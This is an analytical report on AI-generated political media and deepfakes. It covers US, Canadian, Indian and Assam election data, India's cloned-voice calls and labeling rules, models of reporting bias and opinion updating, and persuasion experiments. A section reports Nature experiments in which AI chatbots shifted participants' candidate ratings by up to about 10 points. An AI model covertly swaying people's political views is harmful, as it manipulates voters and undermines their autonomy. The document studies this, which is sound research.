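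The gap of 0.01 between candidates for Congress and for state legislatures comes from a regression that also accounted for party, incumbency, funding and state law. The regression left out mayors, governors and attorneys general because their funding data were missing. Candidates for Congress may score higher partly because more of their material came from X. The researchers found accounts on X for 66 percent of US House candidates in 2024 but only 27 percent of candidates for state houses. Among candidates with both an X account and a website, the X material scored 0.057 and the website 0.047, a difference as large as the one between offices.

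Incumbency mattered more than the level of office. Incumbents scored about 20 percent lower than challengers on use of AI content. Challengers' lack of money does not seem to be the reason, since better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI content. In a separate comparison, federal candidates in states with election AI laws used slightly less of it than those in other states, and there was no detectable difference among state and city candidates. The main regression, however, pointed the other way.

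The scores count all AI content, so they do not measure deception. "Local" mainly means mayors of large cities and state capitals, and the study has no council or school board candidates. It also excludes video and anything that outsiders publish about a candidate, where most attacks would be. The Wesleyan Media Project found that outside groups paid for 82 percent of the advertising in the Ohio Senate race in early October 2026 and 77 percent in Texas.

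### Posts by the public in Canada

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* analyzed 187,778 posts with images that ordinary accounts shared on X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and 29, 2025, the week of the federal vote. A detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images. The paper calls all of these deepfakes, but the figure covers AI images of any kind, including memes and altered logos.

In tests on images from the same platforms, the detector caught 77.9 percent of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of real ones. Correcting for both kinds of error, as with the British poll, puts the true share at about 6.6 percent.

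On X, AI images made up 7.9 percent of the posts in the sample but received only 0.5 percent of the views. Politically harmful AI images received 0.1 percent of all views. Images that imitated realistic news photographs were relatively rare but drew more views than most other political categories.

The study covers a single national election, and its search terms favored national politics. On X, the researchers searched for the names of leading politicians and general hashtags such as "#cdnpoli", and excluded accounts with fewer than 100 followers. The sample would therefore have missed a fake about a candidate in one district shared by someone with 60 followers.

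### Cases in smaller races

Few deepfakes have been documented in American races below statewide office. The best-known is still the satirical ad about Adrian Perkins in the 2022 mayoral race in Shreveport, Louisiana. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite it as a case of a candidate partly blaming a deepfake for a defeat, but nobody has measured how many votes it changed. The Associated Press published its account of the ad well over a year after the vote, whereas journalists exposed the New Hampshire robocall quickly.

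A more recent case is the May 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's fourth congressional district. PolitiFact lists a Louisville Public Media report on AI deepfake ads that attacked both the incumbent, Thomas Massie, who lost, and the challenger, Ed Gallrein. President Trump had endorsed Gallrein. Total spending reached $33 million, and almost $10 million of the advertising came in the final week. The case shows that a race can lack the protection of party cues and still receive heavy attention.

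Neither case involves an unlabeled fake that deceived voters in a little-noticed race, the scenario behind most warnings about local elections. Such cases may be rare, or most may go undiscovered.

### How unequal attention distorts the counts

Most lists of incidents depend on somebody noticing a fake, recognizing it as one and telling a journalist, fact-checker or researcher. All of this is more likely in a race that many people follow. The number of fakes on a list is

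recorded fakes = number of races × share of races with a fake × chance that someone records it

In 2024, 469 seats in Congress and 5,807 state legislative seats were up for regular election. Suppose 2 percent of the races at each level attracted one fake each. That would make about 9 fakes in congressional races and 116 in state legislative races. If people recorded 90 percent of the congressional fakes but only 5 percent of the state ones, a database would contain about 8 congressional fakes and 6 state ones. Dividing these counts by the number of seats would make a congressional race look 18 times as likely to attract a fake, although the true rates were identical.

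The rates are invented, but the same arithmetic can test how much of a recorded difference reporting bias might explain. If a database lists 18 times as many fakes per large race as per small race, the true rates are equal only if people are 18 times as likely to record a fake in a large race. If they are only 6 times as likely, large races really do attract three times as many fakes each. Reporting bias therefore weakens the evidence that attackers prefer famous races without proving that they don't. Checking a random sample of small races as closely as reporters follow a Senate race would provide better evidence.

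The Wesleyan count may have the same bias, since it uses news reports to find some of its ads. Gueorguieva and colleagues largely avoid this bias by starting with candidates, but they miss attacks by everyone else.

### What attackers gain

Attackers' motives offer another way to judge where fakes are likely, whatever the databases contain. For someone who wants to change a result, the expected benefit of a fake is roughly

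(increase in the chance of winning × value of winning) − cost − (chance of getting caught × penalty)

Domestic rivals are the only attackers who reliably care about small races. A council seat may bring a salary, influence over a building permit or the end of a long personal feud. If a fake raised a candidate's chance of winning a council seat by 5 percentage points and a Senate seat by only 0.1 points, the Senate seat would have to be worth more than 50 times as much to be the better target. It easily could be for a party or a wealthy donor, but the comparison hardly matters to a local candidate, who can realistically win only the council seat.

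Deepfakes may also have less effect in races where voters already see many other messages. Simon and Altay call additional content in a major election "another drop in the ocean" and accept that AI content could have more impact where few messages circulate. But they doubt it would work better there than genuine material or cruder fakes, which a local rival could use instead.

The penalty for getting caught can be severe. In a survey that Greenwood reports, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. The New Hampshire robocall took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to the magician who made it, but the political consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, PolitiFact reported. Such risks deter people only if they are likely to be identified, which is less likely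 where there are few reporters, although a small town may also have few suspects. The Texas sponsors put their names on their ads despite the risk of a backlash, perhaps because they wanted to please supporters as much as to persuade anyone else.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that most political misinformation reaches people who seek out claims that fit what they already believe, so the main audience for a fake is partisans who need no persuading. That gives attackers a reason to choose famous, divisive politicians, about whom millions of people already hold strong views. A candidate for a non-partisan water board has no comparable group of opponents ready to believe bad news. But Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument may apply best to close, polarized contests between parties with similar means of reaching voters. It applies less well to a local race in which most people have no opinion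 of the candidates yet.

*Pranksters and people who earn money from clicks* mostly want an audience, and the election result may not matter to them. A clip of a president suits them better than one of a county clerk because it can amuse viewers anywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information in 2024. The main exception would be a local joke made for people who know its target, which could reach much of a small electorate without anyone elsewhere hearing of it.

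Foreign states have the least obvious interest in small races. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) includes "foreign influencers" among those who have used AI to spread propaganda around elections, but little public evidence shows how they choose between races. Sanctions, military aid and trade are national decisions, so foreign states have more reason to target presidential and congressional races. A foreign government might still care about a mayor whose city has a naval base, or a state legislator who could block a factory.

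Some governments may want to damage trust in elections, whoever wins. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios, in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that the more artificial media people consume, the less they may be able to tell true from false, or even care. A famous race offers a larger audience, but a small one could serve as well if a fake appeared to have decided it, because that would become national news.

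## How synthetic media reached voters in India

Indian parties have spent years building ways to send messages straight to voters' phones, and they now send synthetic media the same way. This makes India a good place to study reach, the step at which voters see or hear a fake. About 969 million people were eligible to vote in the 2024 general election, which filled the 543 elected seats in the lower house of parliament, an average of about 1.8 million voters per seat. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) ran against an alliance that included Congress, the main opposition party.

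### Cloned calls, translated speeches and dead leaders

Some of the largest campaigns used ordinary phone calls. WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) reports more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began, a figure from one of India's largest business messaging companies. Another company, iToConnect, made 25 million calls in two weeks in two southern states, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. An executive there said that a call from a human cost about 4 rupees and an AI call half a rupee. At the AI price, it would cost about $1,800 to call the 300,000 people a BJP worker in the city of Ajmer hoped to reach.

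iToConnect had made 20 million similar calls before state elections in 2023. Voters came to party offices to say how pleased they were that the candidate had called and used their name. They did not know that they had been listening to an AI. This account comes from a company that sells the calls, however, and it gives no measurement of their effect on votes.

Parties also made synthetic video and audio of dead leaders. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, a conference of one party's youth wing showed a video of its late leader M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who died in 2018, addressing the event. The rival party released an audio message in the cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. Dawn's *Ghost in the machine* quotes the message as calling the state government "corrupt and useless". Vijay Vasanth, the Congress candidate in Kanyakumari, used a two-minute video in which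 his dead father, who had represented the area in parliament, asked people to vote for his son. In another state, hundreds of thousands of voters received calls from a clone of Modi's voice endorsing a local candidate. Voters recognize famous voices like these, but not the voice of an obscure candidate.

AI translated Modi's Hindi speeches into at least eight other languages. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (Schneier on Security, 2024) estimates that parties spent $50 million on authorized AI content and concludes that most of the use was constructive.

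Two of the best-known unauthorized fakes showed the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticizing Modi and asking people to vote for Congress. Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya report in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* that the two videos drew more than half a million views in about a week. An X post by Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with 16,000 followers, drew 438,000 of those views even though X had marked the video as "manipulated media". The post disappeared within hours of Reuters asking the party about it. Half a million views is small for an electorate of 969 million, and far below the number of authorized calls.

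### What fact-checkers found

AI accounted for little of the false material that fact-checkers examined in 2024. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) analyzed election checks by the Indian site BOOM, and Logically Facts (2024), another fact-checking organization, published its own count. The table also includes BOOM's totals for all subjects, taken from BOOM for 2024 and from *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) for 2025.

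| Count | Period | Items checked | AI-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM, general election | March–May 2024 | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Logically Facts, general election | February 1–June 4, 2024 | 224 | 8 | 3.6% |
| BOOM, all subjects | 2024 | 1,291 | 108 | 8.4% |
| BOOM, all subjects | 2025 | 1,067 | 219 | 20.5% |

Nine of BOOM's 12 election items were voice clones. Old or unrelated footage made up about 43 percent of both election counts. In one of the most damaging clips, a cheapfake, somebody had edited a speech by the home minister, Amit Shah, so that he seemed to promise an end to job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes. The BJP and several news organizations wrongly called it a deepfake.

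A laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months but received about 800 to 1,000. Mayank Vatsa, a professor there, thought language was one reason. Most deepfake research had focused on English, and good fakes in Hindi or regional languages took more money and effort. That obstacle has probably shrunk since then, although the rise in BOOM's 2025 figures also includes scams and other material unrelated to elections.

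BOOM's methods can explain why it counted 12 AI fakes in an election with more than 50 million cloned calls. The count covers work in English, Hindi and Bangla, so it would probably miss a voice message circulating in Telugu. Fact-checkers also look for false claims, and a cloned call from a candidate who approved the script may contain none.

Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* used WhatsApp data that about 400 people in rural India donated from more than 1,000 groups. It focused on roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6 percent, were AI-made, including images of a supposed new train station in Ayodhya. During the 2024 election, Garimella gave a similar estimate, "maybe 1%", in Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024).

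### Why creators preferred to persuade openly

*Generative Propaganda* offers an explanation for the shortage of deceptive fakes. The researchers interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India in June 2024. In both places they spoke to people who work against manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants, influencers and founders of AI companies.

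The study divides AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promotes or attacks the politician.

| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the politician has authorized, such as speeches dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders in a film scene about failure | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

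The researchers use the word "deepfake" only for the hidden attacks, which most interviewees had expected but seldom saw. In the wider sense, any of the four groups can contain deepfakes.

Indian creators had practical reasons to make their use of AI obvious. Attacking someone with undisclosed AI could bring a defamation charge, and one influencer had become more careful after an arrest. Well-known creators and those with popular pages could also lose future work if clients or followers caught them deceiving people. An obviously exaggerated picture could still make a politician look strong or foolish. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said he deliberately made an image "more cartoony" and that the people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real".

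These interviews are better evidence about professionals than about anonymous attackers. Someone who makes illegal fakes has good reason to avoid researchers, and anyone posting anonymously has little reputation to lose. There was demand for such fakes. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose company made many of the authorized clones, told WIRED that he had received more than 250 requests for unauthorized fakes of political opponents. He said he refused to spread misinformation, but others may have accepted such requests.

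The word "openly" also describes the memes better than the phone calls. Voters who thanked a candidate for calling them had been deceived about who was speaking, even if the candidate agreed with everything said.

In Taiwan, interviewees worried less about single fakes than about floods of posts that drew attention to some stories and away from others. Foreign operators and disposable accounts posted much of this material, and Taiwanese law could do little to deter them.

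### How a fake can stay inside one constituency

Distribution, which Simon and Altay call the "main bottleneck", limits an Indian party less than it limits most attackers. *Generative Propaganda* describes a grey market in which campaigns hire influencers, pay for posts on pages that already have an audience, and send messages directly through encrypted apps. The BJP also has its own workers, more than 4 million of whom use a party app each month. A worker in Ajmer, for example, can use the app to see a list of thousands of local people who have received government benefits.

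In an early example, before the 2020 Delhi state election, the BJP politician Manoj Tiwari approved a video that altered his lips to make him appear to speak English and Haryanvi, a language used in and around Delhi. WIRED reports that it went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups without any mention of AI. A candidate without a party network could have made the same video but would have struggled to distribute it so widely.

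Messages can seem more trustworthy when they come from relatives or community members. Rediff's *'India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social'* (2025) describes false stories spreading through families, caste groups and local WhatsApp communities, where children learn not to question what an older relative forwards.

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so neither the company nor fact-checkers can search them for fakes. Fact-checkers depend on recipients to forward them. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a project of an Indian fact-checking alliance, opened a WhatsApp tipline in March 2024 and had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files by August, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). A larger coalition called Shakti brought together fact-checkers and news publishers to detect fakes earlier and spread corrections, according to GIJN. Both help only when a voter suspects that a message is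 fake and knows where to send it.

Corrections do not necessarily reach the people who saw the original message. Garimella told Context that 40 percent of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked. WhatsApp limits forwarding and labels heavily forwarded messages, according to DW, but these measures are less effective against a party worker who posts separately in many groups.

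A fake about one constituency could reach much of its electorate and go almost unnoticed nationally. If it reached 200,000 people, that would be most of the voters in many state assembly seats, but only 0.02 percent of the national electorate. It would also be unlikely to appear among items from 400 WhatsApp users in a few villages.

There is little direct evidence that synthetic recordings about local candidates have often reached voters in India. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) classified 604 viral items from private groups in one Indian village and found that many were about national politics. But the study selected items that had been forwarded many times, so it could have missed recordings about local candidates, which people have little reason to forward that widely.

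### Seven sets of last days

India voted in seven phases in 2024, between April 19 and June 1, so the final days of the campaign fell on different dates in different places. WIRED cites an Indian election study in which one in four voters decided in the last few days before polls opened.

In the days before Delhi voted in the sixth phase, on May 25, two videos used cloned voices of television news anchors to falsely show Mahabal Mishra, a candidate in West Delhi, ahead in the polls. According to BOOM, one of the anchors, Manak Gupta, publicly denied the video on May 24, leaving one day for the denial to reach voters. Mishra lost. The videos are a rare documented case of AI fakes about a single constituency. They may have come to light because they imitated well-known journalists and concerned a seat in the capital.

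Phased voting can also give corrections time to reach people before they vote. Ranveer Singh warned followers about deepfakes on April 19, when first-phase voters were already going to the polls but the last phase was still six weeks away.

### Election orders and labeling rules

The rules became stricter during and after the 2024 election. The IT ministry first asked platforms to label synthetic content and remove unlawful deepfakes in March 2024. Two of the seven phases of voting were over when the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, issued instructions to parties on May 6. It told them not to circulate deepfakes and to remove any within three hours of learning about them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

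Binding national rules on labeling took effect on February 20, 2026. According to The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026), platforms must label synthetic content, embed permanent identifiers in it and use automated detection tools. They also have three hours to remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice, down from 36. One lawyer called that deadline "practically impossible".

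The Election Commission requires parties and candidates to label AI material as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content" and disclose who produced it. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reports that the label must cover at least 10 percent of the display area, or the first 10 percent of the running time.

Compliance with labelling rules was poor on public platforms. The Quint searched for election videos from January to April 2026 and found 19 AI-generated ones that neither the poster nor the platform had labelled. Official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK, then Tamil Nadu's ruling party, shared several of them. In April the Election Commission of India (2026) reported action against more than 11,000 posts and links in that spring's state elections, but the figure covers every kind of violation and does not show how many involved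 AI.

Private groups are even harder to regulate. The three-hour deadline starts only when somebody gives notice of a fake, so it never applies to one that nobody reports.

### State elections in 2025 and 2026

State elections did not look much safer than the national one for falsehoods in general. BOOM published 307 fact-checks on the 2024 general election and 40 on four elections later that year, in Maharashtra, Haryana, Jharkhand, and Jammu and Kashmir. The gap is mostly due to the number of voters. Those four places had about 150 million eligible voters, so the rate was 0.27 fact-checks per million, compared with 0.32 for the general election. The counts include false claims of every kind, so they can't be used to compare how common AI was.

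There is little evidence about synthetic media in the Bihar election of November 2025. The Quint mentions that Modi told BJP women workers to watch for opponents' use of AI there, but his warning is not evidence that opponents did so. BOOM's annual total does not show how many fakes concerned that election.

The fullest record comes from Assam, a northeastern state that voted on April 9, 2026. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a study by DAHRD, a human rights foundation based in the Netherlands, that found 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram from November 2025 to early April, with more than 45 million views. The study describes a "six-tier content factory" of 273 accounts, in which politicians' pages supplied material to party pages, friendly media and local networks, and it then spread to WhatsApp groups.

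A single Instagram account, Politooons, received 88 percent of the recorded views. Its 102 posts averaged about 394,000 views each, while the other 330 posts, from the wider network, averaged roughly 17,000. The count excludes views inside WhatsApp, which nobody could measure, and includes repeat viewing and people outside Assam.

Many of the posts attacked Gaurav Gogoi, the leader of Congress in Assam. One fake clip showed him reciting Pakistan's national anthem. Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports that the study confirmed 31 deepfakes of Gogoi and accused the Election Commission of taking no action on 119 breaches of the campaign code. Gogoi lost in Jorhat, but the BJP's alliance won 102 of the state's 126 seats, and Rizwan concludes that nobody can establish whether the AI content contributed to Gogoi's defeat.

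The other 2026 cases were more scattered. In West Bengal, BOOM identified a fake security-camera image of Locket Chatterjee, a former BJP member of parliament, at a rival party's office. The Quint found a manipulated clip in which the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, seemed to say the situation was getting out of hand. In Kerala, AI images purported to show Modi staging campaign photographs. In Tamil Nadu, a prominent fake magazine cover predicted a wave of support for the film star Vijay, whose party later finished first. BOOM does not describe the cover as AI-made.

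The clearest difference from 2024 is that many of the AI posts in Assam attacked one state politician, Gogoi. Much of the material drew on local disputes about migration and religion. BOOM's 12 AI items in 2024 covered national leaders, film stars and a few state politicians, including Banerjee. It is unclear whether there were more fakes than in 2024, because DAHRD counted AI posts of every kind in one state over five months, while BOOM counted false claims that its staff chose to check across the country. Better tools would also have increased the numbers in any election held in 2026.

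Indian intelligence officials expect well-known politicians to remain the main targets in 2027, when seven more states vote, according to *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026). These state contests are large compared with most local elections. In the Tamil Nadu seat of Kolathur, where the sitting chief minister lost in 2026, the top two candidates alone received about 161,000 votes. Village council elections are far smaller, and none of these counts covers them.

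## How much voters already know and how far a fake can move them

A voter who has watched a president for four years can weigh one recording against many earlier impressions, but may know only the name of a candidate for state treasurer. A convincing fake should therefore change the voter's opinion of the treasurer candidate more. Research on campaigns mostly supports this, but little of it used deepfakes, and party labels seem to matter at least as much as how well known a candidate is.

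### A simple rule for changing opinions

Suppose a voter's opinion of a candidate is an average of everything the voter has seen and heard, on a scale from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). Give all the earlier impressions together a weight of n, and give a new fake a weight of k. After the fake, the voter's opinion is

new opinion = (n × old opinion + k × impression from the fake) ÷ (n + k)

Subtracting the old opinion from both sides gives the change:

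change = k ÷ (n + k) × (impression from the fake − old opinion)

The fake moves the voter a fraction k/(n + k) of the way from their earlier view to the view they would hold based on the fake alone. Bayesian statistics uses the same formula to combine an existing estimate with new evidence when the errors in both follow a bell curve. In that case, n is the precision of the existing estimate and k is the precision of the new evidence.

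If a voter rates a candidate at 60 and sees a fake that would by itself justify a rating of 10, the gap is 50 points. For a famous candidate, with n = 20 and k = 1, the fake closes 1/21 of the gap and the rating falls by 2.4 points. For an almost unknown candidate, with n = 2 and k = 1, it closes a third of the gap and the rating falls by 16.7 points.

A party cue adds to n, because a voter who knows a candidate is a Democrat already knows a good deal about how that person would govern. In the table, the label is assumed to be worth eight impressions and also to point to a rating of 60.

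| Candidate | n | Share of the gap closed | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, no party label | 20 | 4.8% | 57.6 |
| Famous, with a party label | 28 | 3.4% | 58.3 |
| Unknown, no party label | 2 | 33.3% | 43.3 |
| Unknown, with a party label | 10 | 9.1% | 55.5 |

If the voter rates the opponent at 50, only the unknown candidate without a party label loses the vote. The label reduces the drop in the unknown candidate's rating by about 12 points and the drop in the famous candidate's by less than 1. By this reasoning, obscure candidates in partisan elections have more in common with famous candidates than with obscure candidates in primaries or non-partisan races.

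The weights are invented, and people don't average evidence impartially. Partisans tend to discount bad news about their own side, which lowers k and raises n. Doubts about whether a recording is genuine should lower k too.

### Voters who miss the message

The rule applies only to people who see or hear the fake. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller argued that a message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but have reasons to reject many of them. People who ignore politics have fewer reasons to reject a message but often never receive it.

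Suppose 5 percent of inattentive voters receive a message and 40 percent of those accept it, so it changes the minds of 2 percent of the group. If 40 percent of moderately attentive voters receive it and 20 percent of those accept it, it changes the minds of 8 percent. If 90 percent of very attentive voters receive it and 3 percent of those accept it, it changes the minds of 2.7 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the people who know least are not always the easiest to persuade in practice.

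Hardly any voters pay attention to a race for water commissioner, so few would watch a fake about it on a local Facebook page. The fake might persuade almost everyone who watched it and still change very few votes. Phone calls partly avoid this problem, since the Indian voters who answered calls with cloned voices did not have to be interested in politics to hear them.

### Party labels in campaign experiments

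Field experiments measure how much ordinary campaigning changes votes. A campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone, on the doorstep or through advertising, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters it didn't contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 40 such studies and adds nine new ones conducted with Working America, whose canvassers talked to voters at home during the 2015 and 2016 elections.

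The table gives average effects from the existing studies. Some studies contributed several estimates.

| Contest | Estimates | Average effect on vote choice | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General elections, final two months | 29 | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Ballot measures | 23 | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries | 7 | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign has to contact about 800 people to change one vote. The nine new studies also averaged zero, even though a canvasser had spoken to each voter in person. That makes it unlikely that the messages failed simply because nobody received them, which is the explanation Zaller's argument might suggest.

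The ballot measure result is fairly solid. Twelve of the 23 estimates came from one study of mailings, and ten of those were between 1.6 and 2.8 points. The primary result is much weaker because its interval includes zero. The individual estimates ranged from 0.4 points for robocalls to 42 points for visits by the candidate, though the estimate for visits has a huge margin of error.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between general elections and primaries or ballot measures to the party cue, which only general elections have. Most of the primaries and ballot measures were competitive too, so competition can't explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman also found effects near zero in general elections at every level of government. If obscurity alone made voters easy to persuade, effects should have been larger for lower offices.

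"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found two exceptions in which campaigns did persuade voters. Campaigns could persuade people many months early, but the effect faded before the vote. They could also persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to identify voters who might switch over them. One mailing to such voters had an effect of 3.9 points. Someone could use a deepfake to invent the unpopular position, but would still need to find voters willing to abandon their party over it.

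### Television advertising down the ballot

Voters' lack of knowledge does seem to matter in comparisons large enough to detect small effects. Political scientists examined broadcast television advertising in more than 4,500 US races between 2000 and 2018, from presidential elections to contests for state treasurer. One of their two methods compared neighboring counties in the same state but different television markets, where voters are often alike but see different numbers of political ads.

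The table shows how much a party's vote share rose when it aired 100 more ads than its opponent in the last two months. The ranges come from the two methods. The last column shows the effect of a very large change in advertising, from three standard deviations below the average advantage to three above it.

| Office | Effect of a 100-ad advantage | Effect of a very large change |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points | 0.5 points |
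| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | 1 point |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | 1.35 points |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | 1.6 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | 1.5 points |

An ad's effect was up to 19 times as large in a treasurer's race as in a presidential race. The updating rule can produce a 19-fold difference if n = 2 for the treasurer candidate and n = 56 for the presidential candidate.

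Survey answers suggest that knowledge is the reason. Almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20 to 40 percent could not rate candidates for the House or Senate, and 47 percent could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. Advertising reduced the number of "don't know" answers far more for congressional candidates than for presidential ones.

The effect also seems to have come from persuasion rather than turnout. If an ad brings more Democrats to the polls, every Democrat on the ballot should gain, but ads for one office had little effect on the results for others. Advertising also had no consistent link to the relative turnout of Democrats and Republicans.

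These results can be reconciled with those of Kalla and Broockman, who found no effect at any level, because the advertising effects are so small that most field experiments would miss them, and only two of the 29 general election estimates concerned television. All the offices in the table also had party labels on the ballot. Together, the two sets of results suggest that party labels keep persuasion small in general elections, though somewhat larger when voters know little about the candidates.

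A large effect per ad does not guarantee a large total effect. Each ad had about as much effect in House races as in governors' races, or slightly more. But a change in advertising that was very large for the type of race moved governors' races more, because the amount of advertising varied more in them. An extra vote cost about $365 in advertising in a presidential race, compared with about $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race.

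Even a state treasurer represents an entire state. The comparison includes no races for mayor, council member or judge, most of which have no television advertising to study.

### Conversations with AI chatbots

Researchers have also tried to persuade voters with AI chatbots, using much the same method in several contests. In experiments that Nature published in December 2025, participants rated candidates on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one side, then rated the candidates again. The US conversations lasted about six minutes.

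| Contest | Participants | When | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | About two months before the vote | 3.9 points toward Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 toward Trump |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | About 1,530 | Final week | About 10 points |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | About 2,118 | Final two weeks | About 10 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs | About 500 | 2024 campaign | Roughly 10 to 14 points |

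The candidate figures are for people who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives 1.51 points for movement toward Trump, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* quotes a member of the research team as giving 2.3. The Massachusetts figure comes from Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* and is an average for participants in general.

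In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Lisa Argyle argues that the pattern fits earlier research. Attitudes are harder to change when a contest is prominent and party cues are clear, and the chatbots were least persuasive in the highly polarized United States. The ballot measure on psychedelic drugs gave voters no party label, and many had probably thought little about the issue.

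The results from Canada and Poland fit this pattern less well. Both elections were among the most prominent their countries hold, and the candidates were famous and had party backing, yet opinions moved almost as far as they did on the ballot measure, so fame alone evidently doesn't protect a candidate. A likely explanation is that voters there are less loyal to parties than American voters are, but the countries differ in too many ways to be sure.

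Within the experiments, people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This is more direct evidence about the effect of knowledge, though these people may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as how firmly they supported a party.

Conventional ads also move people less on candidates than on issues. Waldron describes the 3.9-point movement toward Harris as roughly four times the effect of traditional ads in earlier presidential elections, which implies that those ads moved voters by about 1 point. According to Smithsonian magazine, a professionally made video ad typically shifts views on policy issues by about 4.5 points.

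A conversation with a chatbot is a poor stand-in for a deepfake in other ways. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew an AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots tried to do so mainly by offering many factual claims, and when the researchers stopped them from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. A 15-second clip has room for few facts and relies instead on the viewer believing that the candidate really said or did something damaging.

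The ratings also don't measure votes. Political communication researchers Vargiu and Nai caution in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that people outside an experiment can ignore such messages and will hear others that contradict them.

### Experiments with fakes of well-known politicians

Researchers have usually tested deepfakes of prominent politicians, who should be the hardest targets according to the updating rule. In an early test, *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed people a deepfake they had made to discredit a politician. Viewers thought less of the politician afterward, but their opinion of the politician's party did not fall overall, though it did among a small group of voters for whom the researchers had tailored the message.

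In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether video is unusually deceptive. They worked with a professional actor to make fake videos of public officials, then compared them with false stories in text and audio. The sample was 5,750 Americans, according to Poliscidata's *Deepfakes Fool Voters*. The videos were about as credible as the other formats.

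A later Irish experiment tested fakes of Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The fakes fooled some people, but not clearly more than the same story did in plain text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. In the updating rule, k therefore seems to depend more on the claim than on the technology. An unknown candidate may be vulnerable to a false text message for the same reason they are vulnerable to a deepfake.

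People can also turn against a politician after watching a fake video they don't believe. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports experiments with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech (Petrova, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026).

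Participants found the fake videos much less believable than genuine ones, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. A fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not restore those opinions. Most of the drop had faded by the end of the week.

The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician. The updating rule predicts this, because supporters start much further from the impression the fake gives. If a fake suggests a rating of 10, the gap is 70 points for a supporter who rated the politician 80 and only 5 for an opponent who gave a 15. With n = 20 and k = 1, the supporter's rating would fall by 3.3 points and the opponent's by 0.2. But a supporter who goes from 80 to 77 will probably vote the same way, so a fake may measurably damage a politician's reputation without changing any votes.

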